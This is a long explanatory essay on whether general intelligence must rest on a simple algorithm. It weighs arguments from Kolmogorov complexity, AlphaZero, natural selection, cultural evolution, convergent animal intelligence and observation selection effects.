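# Must general intelligence have a simple underlying algorithm? The arguments from evolution, compression and the no-free-lunch theorems

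## What would it mean for general intelligence to have a simple algorithm?

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many unrelated subjects. Beavers build dams and bees build hives by instinct, but humans design dams, skyscrapers and theories of physics without an instinct for any of them. *General intelligence*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, treats this contrast as what a theory has to explain. People who study minds have long disagreed about whether general intelligence comes from a single short method or from many separate methods, each good for something in particular.

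Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, argued that intelligence comes from a collection of many methods, not a single simple one. The *Prologue* of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986) sets out a plan to build a mind from many small processes, called "agents", that are each mindless alone. Near the end, in *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, Minsky asks what magical trick makes us intelligent and answers that "the trick is that there is no trick." He argued that people cope because they have many imperfect methods and can switch when one fails. He also cited neuroanatomical evidence that the brain has hundreds of differently built regions.

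Michael Nielsen admits to a prejudice in favour of a simple algorithm in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. He finds some support in how little genetic information separates human brains from chimpanzee brains, but his main reason is that optimists try more things than pessimists and so discover more. He replies to Minsky that different-looking parts can share principles, just as comets and planets look different but follow the same law of gravity. Nielsen doubts that anyone will ever find a program of up to a thousand lines that implements artificial intelligence, but he thinks researchers should act as though one existed.

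So the two men's views are closer than the slogans suggest. They may not even be disagreeing about the same thing, because "algorithm", "general" and above all "simple" each have several meanings.

### Algorithms and their length

An algorithm is a finite set of definite steps, with rules for which step comes next. A program is an algorithm written out for a particular kind of machine. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, illustrates the difference with Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. Another takes the remainder in one step, without specifying how. Any program that carries out the subtraction version also carries out the remainder version, but the reverse isn't true, because there are other ways to get a remainder. One program can therefore implement several algorithms, at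 different levels of detail.

Seiller then asks whether the complete list of a neural network's numerical settings counts as an algorithm. Formally it could, but he argues that such a list is uninformative, because an algorithm ought to be an intelligible description much smaller than the program it describes. Such a description seems closer to what people want when they ask for the algorithm behind intelligence.

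The standard measure of simplicity is *description length*, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A one-line program can print a million-bit string that repeats "01" half a million times. If the string instead records a million coin tosses, almost certainly no program much shorter than the string will print it. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n−k bits, so fewer than one string in 2^k has a description more than k bits shorter than itself. For a saving of more than 20 bits, that is less than one in a million, so most strings are not simple. A short program proves that an object is simple, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the object is complex.

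The measure depends on the programming language, though only up to a constant. A program written in language A will run in language B if a translator for A, itself written in B, comes first. Hence

K_B(x) ≤ K_A(x) + c,

where K_A(x) and K_B(x) are the description lengths of x in the two languages and c is the length of the translator, which is the same for every x. Against a million-bit string, a translator of a few thousand bits barely matters. Against a claim about thousand-line programs it is a real nuisance. Someone could invent a language in which one symbol stands for an entire working mind, and the shortest program for intelligence would then be one character long. Nobody would be impressed, but there are milder versions of the same trick, such as a page of machine-learning code that calls on libraries far longer than itself. "Short" means something only once the language is an ordinary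 one and somebody has counted the libraries.

### General and universal

In December 2025 the AI researcher Yann LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence is a meaningless idea, because human intelligence is itself highly specialised. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with *universal* intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. The distinction is worth keeping, since a universal intelligence would be competent at every possible problem, while a general one is competent at the wide range of problems that arise in the real world.

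No finite mind can solve every problem, so a mind can fail at some problems and still be general. The LessWrong entry gives an example in which someone picks a long random string, publishes only a cryptographic hash of it, and asks for the string. The person who picked the string can answer immediately, but if the cryptography is sound, no reasoner that fits inside the physical universe can work it out from the hash.

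Hassabis also claimed, more boldly, that brains can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, reply that with finite time, memory and attention, humans handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims could be true whether competence over the real world's problems takes one method or thousands.

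According to the same paper, a method does better on a class of problems only by assuming something about that class. This point matters more for simplicity. Suppose a learner sees the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule 2n continues with 8. The rule 2n + (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/3 fits the three numbers equally well and continues with 10. The learner cannot choose between them from the data alone, so it must already prefer one. That preference is its *inductive bias*, and a preference for the shorter rule is a *simplicity bias*. Any algorithm for general intelligence needs a bias that suits the real world, and the bias counts towards the algorithm's length.

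### The search, the learner and what it learns

Three things might be simple. The *outer search* is the process that produces a learner, such as natural selection or a human research programme. The *starting learner* is the machinery a system has before any experience. The *learned content* is everything the system has stored and can do after experience.

A simple learning algorithm can produce a program that plays chess extremely well. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes DeepMind's program AlphaZero, whose method can be explained almost completely in a few sentences. The program starts with the rules of a game and a neural network whose adjustable numbers (its "weights") are random, and then plays against itself. At each position it simulates continuations, using the network's estimates of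 which moves are promising and who is winning. Training then adjusts the weights to bring the network's move estimates closer to the results of the simulations, and its forecasts closer to how the games ended. After four hours of training, AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish, a champion chess program full of hand-tuned knowledge, and the fully trained version lost none of the 100 games in a match against it. The same method, with almost identical training settings, also learned Go and the Japanese game shogi.

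The starting learner here is small. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) say that the code behind Go-playing networks fits on a few computer screens. They add that under 100 lines can define a network that learns to recognise objects and ends up with millions of weights. The learned content is large, and AlphaZero needs a new set of weights for every game. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a trained shogi network cannot play Go well. The outer search was decades of human work on game-playing programs, most of it on quite different designs.

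Distinguishing the starting learner from what it learns helps in reading Minsky and Nielsen. Minsky's catalogue of mental diversity includes "instinctive" protominds and machinery inherited from fish and reptiles, which belong to the starting learner. It also includes the many ways a person learns to reach each goal, and the heritage of language and culture, which are learned content. Only the first group counts against a simple starting learner. Nielsen doesn't say whether his thousand lines would have to include a library that the program read to become intelligent.

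By the strict definition, AlphaZero's chess weights are simple too, because a short program produces them from only the rules of chess and a stream of random numbers. Running the program again with the same random numbers, on hardware that adds no randomness of its own, gives the same weights. Their description length therefore can't be much more than that of the code plus a seed for the random-number generator. An object-recognition network's weights, by contrast, depend on photographs that no short program is likely to generate. When Lillicrap and Kording offer Go as a game with no known compact way to judge a position, they must mean more than description length, something like "no short rule that gives an answer in reasonable time".

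### Short, cheap, compact, clear

Running time matters because a short program may be far too slow to use. A program for perfect chess takes about a page of code: it follows every legal continuation to the end of the game and chooses its move by assuming that each side plays its best. In *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, Hsu (2025) reviews the mathematician Claude Shannon's estimate of how long this would take. With about 30 legal moves in a position, one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and forty such pairs give 10^120 variations. Shannon concluded that a machine checking a million variations a second would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move, though the division actually gives a figure closer to 10^106. Hsu estimates that modern hardware could be about 10^8 times faster, which would still be far too slow.

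So chess has a simple algorithm, but one that is useless in practice. The same problem arises for general intelligence. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, considers every program that might be generating its observations and gives more weight to the shorter ones. It can be defined in a few lines, but no computer can run it. The claim that general intelligence has a simple algorithm is therefore interesting only if that algorithm can work with a feasible amount of computation.

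In *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?*, the pseudonymous writer DragonGod (2022) calls a method compact if it is a single procedure rather than a collection of narrower ones. DragonGod counts AIXI as short but not compact, presumably because it works by searching through infinitely many specialised programs.

An algorithm could also be simple in the sense that people can understand it. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, argue that human understanding tends towards a few statable principles partly because people have to show others that they understand and pass their understanding on. A system under pressure only to predict well doesn't have to do either, so it can end up with what they call opaque understanding, which is accurate prediction from a vast and illegible model. Even a short program can be hard to understand, because compressing a program to its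 minimum length often makes each part do several jobs.

| | Short? | Compact? | Cheap to run? | Clear to people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive chess search | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stockfish (2016) | Less so | No, many special rules | Yes | Piece by piece |
| AlphaZero's training method | Yes | More or less | No, thousands of chips | Yes |
| AlphaZero's trained chess network | Only by way of rerunning the training | Unclear | Yes, next to its training | No |

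### One method, many, or a maker of methods

DragonGod frames the dispute as two hypotheses. Under the *compact hypothesis*, there are efficient methods for handling real-world problems that aren't just collections of narrow methods. Under the *ensemble hypothesis*, general methods of this kind either don't exist or are all hopelessly inefficient, and a general intelligence works by selecting, generating and combining narrow methods.

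If the compact hypothesis is right, a system that gets better at predicting one kind of thing should get better at predicting many, whereas under the ensemble hypothesis it has to learn each domain more or less separately. DragonGod infers that better algorithms would improve performance in every domain at once in a compact world, so AI progress could be fast, but that progress would be slower in an ensemble world. The LessWrong entry describes this transfer between skills in terms of distance. Someone who can drive blue cars can drive red ones with no further practice, while a program that plays noughts and crosses is no nearer to recognising cats. Most pairs of real skills lie somewhere between these extremes, and people who believe strongly in general intelligence tend to think the distances are short.

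A commenter on DragonGod's post objected that there is a third possibility, a general learner that builds special-purpose methods for tasks like chess or carpentry as it needs them, rather than having a fixed stock. Getting better at building these methods would help it across domains. The commenter added that even a single all-purpose method would need knowledge specific to each domain, since familiarity with particular arrangements of chess pieces is no use in Go.

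DragonGod replied that the ensemble hypothesis had mostly meant this already, since a fixed stock could never cover all the problems in the world. But DragonGod thought a better builder would mainly learn new domains faster, rather than become more accurate in all the old ones. AlphaZero is consistent with both sides of the exchange. An improved training method could help in chess, shogi and Go after retraining, while an improved shogi network helps only in shogi.

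The specialist-building hypothesis looks like the most important of the three because it removes much of the conflict between the other two. One short procedure could build a large, messy collection of specialists. The main question is then whether that procedure really is short, which we can't determine from the complexity of an adult brain's skills or a trained network's weights.

### Must, can and is

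The claim that general intelligence must be simple is much stronger than the claim that it can be. One working example, from any source, would show that it can be simple. The stronger claim rules out every complicated route to general intelligence, so one counterexample would refute it. Since anyone could pad a simple mind with useless code, the stronger claim has to be about what remains once the useless parts are removed.

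The claim that general intelligence is simple in humans is weaker than the claim that it must be simple and stronger than the claim that it can be. DragonGod reads the human brain as an ensemble and treats that as evidence, not proof, against the compact hypothesis, since evolution may have settled on an ensemble early and had no path from there to a compact design. Nielsen takes a simple algorithm for intelligence to mean one that thinks along essentially the same lines as the brain. A hopelessly complicated brain would count against that version of the idea, but engineers might still be able to build something simpler. A proof that natural selection could only have found a simple learner would settle the human case, but it wouldn't show that a research programme with other tools must also end up with a simple one.

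## Does a blind search with a simple goal show that its product is simple?

The best-known attempt to settle the human case starts from how crude natural selection is. Its supporters seldom spell out every step, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Natural selection rewarded only one thing, leaving descendants.
2. It searched by small random changes to genes, with no foresight.
3. It nevertheless produced minds that can do mathematics and fly to the Moon, which it never selected for.
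4. A search this crude finds only targets that are simple or easy to reach.
5. So general intelligence has a simple core.

The main problem is the "or" in step 4. Step 5 follows if selection finds only simple targets, but not if it also finds complicated targets that happen to be easy to reach.

Much of the material comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) calls natural selection "slow, stupid, and blind" and supports this with standard formulas from population genetics. A new mutation with a reproductive advantage of s has only about a 2s chance of spreading to a whole population. If it does, the spread takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. With a 3% advantage and half a million individuals, the mutation dies out about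 94% of the time and otherwise needs about 875 generations to spread. Yudkowsky infers that if a process this bad can build a human mind, the problem can't be very hard for engineers, who can plan ahead and change several parts at once.

That conclusion is about difficulty, not simplicity. By 2022 Yudkowsky was also making the stronger claim that a relatively simple core structure explains why complicated cognitive machines work, and why general intelligence exists instead of many unrelated special-purpose solutions. His evidence was the transfer in step 3. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* relies on the same fact. It uses "general intelligence" to mean whatever lets human brains do astrophysics and category theory (a very abstract branch of mathematics), even though selection never favoured anyone for doing either.

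Twenty years earlier, Yudkowsky had argued nearly the opposite. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he called intelligence "the complex expression of a complex set of principles". He blamed many of AI's failures on "physics envy", the hope that one unifying idea would explain the mind as a few equations explain motion. He was reasoning from evolution then too, and quoted the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who say that evolution has no special tendency to build designs on simple and general principles. In his account, our ancestors accumulated complicated, non-general machinery until it happened to include everything that general intelligence needed.

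The two positions are partly compatible, since a short theory can explain why a complicated machine works. The theory of aerodynamics, for example, is much shorter than the blueprints of an airliner. But in 2002 Yudkowsky thought the principles were complex too, so his view did change. The basic facts about natural selection had not changed, which suggests that they aren't enough to decide the question.

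### A short goal and a complicated product

Selection for leaving descendants also produced the immune system, which is complicated. One of its many branches, the complement system, uses more than thirty proteins to mark bacteria and punch holes in them.

The immune system is a good comparison because part of it is general. White blood cells shuffle segments of their genes at random to make a huge variety of receptors, and the cells whose receptors fit an invader multiply. In the early twentieth century, the immunologist Karl Landsteiner found that animals could make antibodies even against synthetic chemicals that none of their ancestors could have encountered. So natural selection produced a system that can handle problems that played no part in its selection. The system's central procedure is simple enough to state in a sentence, but the machinery that carries it out is very complex.

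The brain may well be like this, as someone who believes in a simple core of intelligence could reply. But the core would then be simple only in that a person can state it briefly, and a working mind might still need the rest of the machinery.

Description length makes the general point more exact. Imagine a full record of the rule of selection, the environment in which it operated, and every chance event along the way, including which mutations occurred and which animals died under falling trees. A program could combine these records to reproduce the result, so

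K(product) ≤ K(rule) + K(environment) + K(chance events) + c,

where K is description length and c is the length of the program that does the combining. The rule takes a line or two, but the next two terms are enormous. For AlphaZero they came to no more than the rules of chess and a short random seed, but nobody knows of a short seed for four billion years of life on Earth.

This is only an upper bound. Selection might have put very little of that information into the brain, so the inequality doesn't show that the brain is complex. We can infer almost nothing about the brain's complexity from the shortness of the rule.

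We also have reasons to expect selection to build complicated things. In the vertebrate eye, nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they exit. In the octopus eye, the fibres run behind the cells, so there is no blind spot. The vertebrate arrangement looks like an early accident that later parts came to depend on, so no small mutation can now undo it, and a full description of a vertebrate has to include it.

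Yudkowsky himself explains how such dependence builds up. Suppose gene A is useful alone and spreads. Gene B, useful only alongside A, can then spread too, followed by C, which needs both. If a new version of A then appears that needs B and C, the result is a machine that fails when any part is missing, even though every step was a small improvement. He says selection produces machinery like this "naturally and automatically". That is hard to reconcile with a rule that blind search finds only simple things.

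The computer scientist Jeff Clune argues that a simple search can produce intelligence, but he doesn't infer that the product is simple. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) cites Darwinian evolution as proof, describing it as an extremely simple algorithm that produced human intelligence. He proposes building "AI-generating algorithms" that would likewise discover network designs, learning rules and training environments for themselves. He expects the result to be a complex machine whose workings we don't understand. He also says natural evolution needed "unfathomable amounts of computation", so intelligence may not have been easy to reach.

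### How a blind search finds a random string

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins demonstrated what selection can do, using a line from *Hamlet* as the target: METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. The line has 28 characters, counting spaces. Each character can be one of 26 letters or a space, so there are 27^28, or about 1.2 × 10^40, possible strings. A computer guessing a trillion complete strings a second would need around 4 × 10^20 years to try them all.

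Now let the search keep its partial successes. A simplified version of Dawkins's program starts with a random string. At each try it picks one of the 28 positions at random, puts a random symbol there, and keeps the change unless the number of correct characters goes down. When k characters are still wrong, a try corrects one of them with probability

(k/28) × (1/27) = k/756,

so the next correction takes 756/k tries on average. A random starting string has about 27 characters wrong, and the whole search therefore takes about

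756 × (1/27 + 1/26 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 2,900 tries.

Dawkins's own program bred many copies in each generation and kept the best. It reached the target in 43 generations on its first run.

The calculation doesn't depend on the target being English. The search would still take about 2,900 tries if the target were 28 characters chosen at random. Such a string almost certainly has no description much shorter than its own length of about 133 bits (28 characters at log₂ 27, or 4.75, bits each). So a blind search can quickly find a target that is as complex as any string of its length can be.

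The search is fast because its score rewards partial matches. If the score were all or nothing, the search would need something like 10^40 tries, even for a target as simple as 28 copies of the letter A.

One objection to Dawkins's program is that its scoring rule contains the answer, so the rule is at least as complex as the target, whereas the rule of natural selection is short. Moving the target out of the rule fixes this. Suppose the target is written on a wall and the scoring rule is "count the matches with whatever is on the wall". That rule is short whatever the target is, and the 133 bits now come from the environment. "Leave more descendants" is the same kind of rule, because which organisms leave more descendants depends on the local parasites, predators, food and neighbours.

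Dawkins warned that the example is also misleading because evolution has no distant target and each intermediate form has to be useful in its own right. Selection can find only designs that it can reach through small changes, each at least tolerable when it arises. This limits how selection can reach a design, but not how long the design's description can be.

One could still defend step 4 by showing that simple designs have more such paths leading to them. Mutations might produce regular, repetitive structures more often than irregular ones. Or improvements to a general learner might help in so many situations that selection keeps favoring them, in which case we would expect intelligence to have evolved repeatedly. Both ideas are reasonable, but they need evidence about mutations and brains, which the blindness of the search and the simplicity of its goal don't provide.

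### Where human generality came from

The claim that selection produced minds that do mathematics leaves out a lot, since people with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years without any algebra. Step 3 is therefore less safe than it looks, even though calculus presumably didn't help anyone survive on the savannah.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), credits much of human ability to accumulated culture rather than individual cleverness. He gives the example of the explorers Burke and Wills, who died in 1861 beside an Australian creek where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers ate the same fern as the Yandruwandha but hadn't learned how to prepare it safely. Henrich also cites experiments in which children aged two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and causes, but were far better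 at learning from a demonstration.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope applies a similar idea to step 3. He argues that humans became general by passing on what they learned, so that each generation grew up with better training data than the last, and not through a small change to the brain's design. In other animals, nearly everything an individual has learned is lost when it dies, and only genes carry information forward.

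Pope supports this with a rough calculation. If a brain makes two learning updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the culture, culture still moves about 100,000 times faster than genes. The figure is uncertain because it treats one brain update as equal to one generation of selection, and nobody knows how the two compare. Pope thinks the brain's updates are probably better. Even if the estimate is too high by a factor of a thousand, culture would still be much faster.

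Yudkowsky anticipated this explanation and doubted that it was enough. He argued that even if a device could copy skills directly from one chimpanzee's brain to another's, chimpanzees would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years, because culture needs brains that can absorb it. Humans also seem to have become good at reasoning and at accumulating culture at roughly the same time, and that coincidence needs explaining. A few scientists have contributed far more than their share, which suggests that the quality of individual minds matters too.

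These replies seem right, but they support only a weaker premise than the original. The weaker premise is that selection had to produce a learner that could pick up existing mathematics from other people and occasionally add to it, which is less demanding than producing one that could invent mathematics from scratch. It's still a striking ability, because the same child can learn algebra, sailing or Finnish. Culture explains where the learned content came from, but it doesn't explain the starting learner, and neither Henrich's nor Pope's argument establishes whether that learner's algorithm is short.

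On a rival account, that learner is an ordinary primate brain with more neurons. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel dissolved brains into a uniform suspension and counted the cell nuclei. She found that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly the number expected for a primate brain of its size. An African elephant has about three times as many, but nearly all of them are in its cerebellum. Its cerebral cortex has under 6 billion, compared with about 16 billion in ours.

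If scaling explains the difference between humans and other apes, the difference is simple to describe, because an instruction to make more of the same adds very few bits. Yudkowsky agrees that human brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains, without many new organs, but he doubts that size explains most of the difference. Our brains are only about four times larger than a chimpanzee's, and selection can change the size of an organ quickly. If size were enough, he argues, early hominids would have evolved into humans in much less time. He thinks most of the gap is due to better algorithms, which made larger brains more worthwhile.

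Yudkowsky's argument assumes that nothing else limited brain size. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and a large head makes birth dangerous. Hominids may have had to find better food before they could support more neurons. Yudkowsky discusses the problem of birth but notes that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, so the limit can't have been very strict.

This disagreement hardly matters to whether intelligence is simple, because both sides agree that humans and chimpanzees share most of their neural machinery. Yudkowsky calls human intelligence the icing on a cake that is chimpanzee intelligence. The few hundred thousand generations since the two lines split limit only how much selection could add after the split, and the shared machinery had hundreds of millions of years before that to become complicated.

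### A change in what selection favoured

In his 2018 blog post *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested a different explanation for the gap. He was arguing against the view that apes turned into humans so quickly that AI might make a similar sudden leap. Christiano replied that chimpanzees hadn't been selected for skill at technology, science or accumulating culture, which matters greatly to humans but little to a chimpanzee living as chimpanzees do. Once culture became useful, selection started to favour the abilities behind it, and they improved rapidly. Humans have a much less dramatic advantage on the tasks that chimpanzees did evolve for.

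Richard Ngo, who named this the "changing selection pressures argument" in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), asked whether there are simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. A comment on his post, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, answers that there obviously are, because humans could not have evolved otherwise. The only alternative it mentions is a freak event in which fifty necessary mutations arrived together.

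But as in the weasel program, fifty changes can arrive one after another, each simple and slightly useful when it comes, and still form a set as irregular as a random string. The first few may already help with culture. Human evolution must have followed a path of small changes, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone could summarise the path in a few lines.

Christiano's argument weakens step 3 because it makes humans look less like an accident. If selection favoured language, teaching and imitation for a million years or more, then humans are specialists in learning from each other. This explains why humans pulled away from chimpanzees so fast, but it doesn't explain why abilities that evolved for purposes like making stone tools and gossiping transfer to something as distant as category theory. That transfer remains the best evidence for some kind of general method in the human brain, which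 could be compact or could be the specialist-builder that DragonGod and his commenter were discussing.

### What did selection find?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposes a way to separate the evolved part of a mind from the learned part. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he compares the genome to the source code of a machine-learning project, a lifetime of learning to running the training, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained program. In this comparison, evolution corresponds to the engineers who wrote the code. It found the initial learner and did not have to find the adult's knowledge of trucks, grammar or tax law.

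This makes a simple core much easier to believe in. Byrnes thinks that what a learner learns is "horrifically complicated", because the world is, but that learning algorithms work by simple, general principles. His examples include the principles that what has happened before will happen again and that things are often made of other things. He thinks the neocortex runs a single learning algorithm of this sort. He doesn't make the same claim about all the rest of the brain, where other circuits have to regulate the heart, produce a fear of large hairy spiders and calculate the rewards that the neocortex learns from.

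Byrnes's reasoning doesn't support step 4, however. He says automated search is the best way to design things that take little computation to run and are too complicated for people to design by hand. He thinks learning algorithms meet neither condition, so he expects people to keep inventing them directly. If automated search is best for designing complicated things, then finding something by blind search doesn't suggest that it's simple.

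Byrnes's main evidence is that humans invented and understood every successful learning algorithm so far. But humans can only invent what they can understand, a limit that doesn't apply to evolution, so this record would look much the same whether or not better, messier learning algorithms exist. Byrnes may still be right about the neocortex, but the case for that depends on evidence from the brain.

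The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical that a few general principles account for most of intelligence. He debated the future of AI with Yudkowsky in a series of blog posts in late 2008, which MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). One of Hanson's examples is Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the tools didn't make the team extraordinarily productive, even at improving their tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubts that a few more key insights would have saved it. He argues that most tools also need "thousands of small insights" that accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

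Hanson took a similar view of minds. He defended Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and sympathised with Lenat's belief that AI programs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. On this view, people overestimate how much a mind's architecture matters compared with how many particular things it knows.

Yudkowsky thought that brains differed from Engelbart's tools because improvements in thinking feed back into further improvement. His 2013 report adds an argument from the fossil record. If each improvement in hominid minds had been much harder to find than the last, other species should have had time to nearly catch up. Humans are instead far ahead of every other species in intelligence, while none of the millions of poisonous species, he points out, has come to dominate the use of poison.

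Hanson explained lopsided outcomes without appealing to a powerful central insight. He thought winners pull further ahead when rivals can't copy them, and chimpanzees couldn't copy hominid genes. This can't be the full explanation, because poisonous species usually can't copy each other's genes either. Something about hominid improvements must have compounded. The obvious candidate is culture, which accumulates the way Hanson describes, through huge numbers of small discoveries by people who mostly never meet.

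So Hanson could be right about what makes humans powerful while Byrnes is right about how they learn. Nearly all of the thousands of small insights might be learned, in which case the starting learner could be short. Or many might be in the genes, as separate adaptations for language, faces, tools and other people. Engelbart's laboratory doesn't help decide between these possibilities, because his engineers all had the same evolved brain and only their knowledge varied.

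## Did intelligence evolve often enough to be called a robust target?

A robust target is an outcome that a search would reach from many starting points and on most reruns. Nobody can rerun the history of life, but lineages that split long ago and then solved the same problem independently are close to separate runs. If intelligence is a robust target, we would expect to find it in distantly related animals whose common ancestors had very little of it. Finding it there would support the idea, which the argument from blind search left open, that many paths of small improvements lead to intelligence.

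### Clever animals on distant branches

The great apes are weak evidence of this kind because our line split from the chimpanzees' only about six million years ago, and both inherited most of their abilities from the same ancestor. In 2006 the psychologists Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call showed that bonobos and orangutans would take away a tool they couldn't use yet and bring it back up to 14 hours later to get food. An ancestor of all the great apes may well have been able to do the same.

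Crows and ravens are a better test, since their last common ancestor with us lived about 300 million years ago. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) cite a crow named Betty, who without training bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Biologists later saw wild crows of her species bending twigs into tools, so she may have been adapting a skill her species already had. Ravens give better evidence of generality. They don't normally use tools or barter in the wild, but in experiments by Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath in 2017, they chose a tool or a token and kept it for use up to 17 hours later. Sceptics replied that the birds had already learned to associate those objects with food.

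The most famous case among parrots is Alex, an African grey whom the psychologist Irene Pepperberg trained for about thirty years. He could name objects and colours, count small sets, and say whether two unfamiliar objects differed in colour or shape. Louis Herman taught a dolphin named Akeakamai a gesture language in which word order changed the meaning, and she followed instructions she had never seen before.

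Octopuses are our most distant relatives among these cases. Shulman and Bostrom date our last common ancestor with them to at least 560 million years ago and describe it as a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses can unscrew jar lids, escape from aquarium tanks and carry shells as shields, according to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025). These feats reveal little about how far an octopus can apply what it learns from one kind of problem to another.

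So flexible learning, memory and tool use have evolved several times. The animals in these experiments did transfer what they had learned, but only to new tasks that resembled familiar ones. No other animal has shown anything like the human progression from making stone tools to doing category theory.

### Similar circuits from different cells

Birds are the case biologists can examine in most detail. Mammals do much of their complicated processing in the neocortex, an outer sheet with six layers of neurons, and birds have nothing that looks like it. But both groups have a pallium, the forebrain region from which the neocortex grows. In the 1960s the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten found that the wiring of a lumpy part of the bird pallium resembled that of the neocortex, and concluded that birds and mammals had inherited the circuits from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later found that the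 two structures grow from different parts of the embryo, and concluded that they had evolved separately. The disagreement lasted for decades, partly because one camp studied adult wiring and the other studied embryos.

Three studies published in *Science* in February 2025 used new methods to study the question. In one of them, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña and colleagues recorded when neurons formed in chick, gecko and mouse embryos, and used the genes active in individual cells to identify each neuron's type and where it settled. The mature circuits were alike across the three species, but their neurons had formed at different times, in different orders and in different places.

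Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, catalogued the cell types of the chicken pallium and compared them with those of mammals and reptiles. Most inhibitory neurons, which dampen the activity of others, had stayed much the same for hundreds of millions of years. Most excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, had diverged, except for a few types in regions such as the hippocampus. Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, used deep learning to compare enhancers, the stretches of DNA that control which genes a cell uses. They also found that inhibitory cells were very similar across species.

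Fernando García-Moreno, who worked on the first two studies, said in UPV/EHU's *Birds Have Developed Complex Brains Independently from Mammals* (2025) that evolution has produced several ways of building complex brains. Experts still disagree about the older argument between Puelles and Karten. Maria Tosches told Quanta that Puelles was right, while Onur Güntürkün thought the findings fit Karten's ideas better. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*, a study of geckos and turtles, indicates that birds and mammals had a shared starting point, because their common ancestor probably already had all the main divisions of the pallium.

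The new work on development also concerned chickens, which aren't considered especially intelligent, and Rueda-Alaña and colleagues compared sensory circuits. The work is good evidence that a similar wiring pattern evolved twice using different cells, but it leaves open whether that pattern is what makes ravens clever.

### Every observer's ancestors succeeded

Shulman and Bostrom explain why we can't simply count the human lineage as one more success. Anyone able to wonder how likely intelligence is to evolve belongs to a lineage in which it did, and this would be true even if only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produced such beings.

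The following example shows how much depends on how we handle this *observation selection effect*. Suppose there are 10^12 suitable planets and two hypotheses that seem equally likely beforehand. The easy hypothesis gives each planet a 0.5 chance of producing a civilisation, and the hard hypothesis gives each a one in a billion chance. For simplicity, assume every civilisation has the same number of members.

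The naive method treats Earth as a planet picked at random and then checked for intelligence. The check finds intelligence with probability 0.5 on the easy hypothesis and 10^−9 on the hard one, so the odds become 500 million to one in favour of the easy hypothesis.

Under the *self-sampling assumption*, observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in some reference class, such as all intelligent beings. The easy hypothesis predicts about 500 billion civilisations and the hard one about 1,000. Either way, every observer lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so the observation has a probability of practically 1 and does not change the odds between the hypotheses.

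The *self-indication assumption* adds that one's own existence favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they contain. Dividing five hundred billion by a thousand gives 500 million, the naive answer again.

| Method | Easy (0.5) | Hard (one in a billion) | Odds for easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive: chance that a random planet succeeds | 0.5 | 10^−9 | 500 million to 1 |
| Self-sampling: chance that an observer sees success at home | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
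| Self-indication: expected number of civilisations | 5 × 10^11 | 1,000 | 500 million to 1 |

The self-sampling result depends on the universe being large. If there were only 1,000 suitable planets, the chance that anyone exists would be about one in a million under the hard hypothesis, so the fact that someone does would favour the easy hypothesis by about a million to one.

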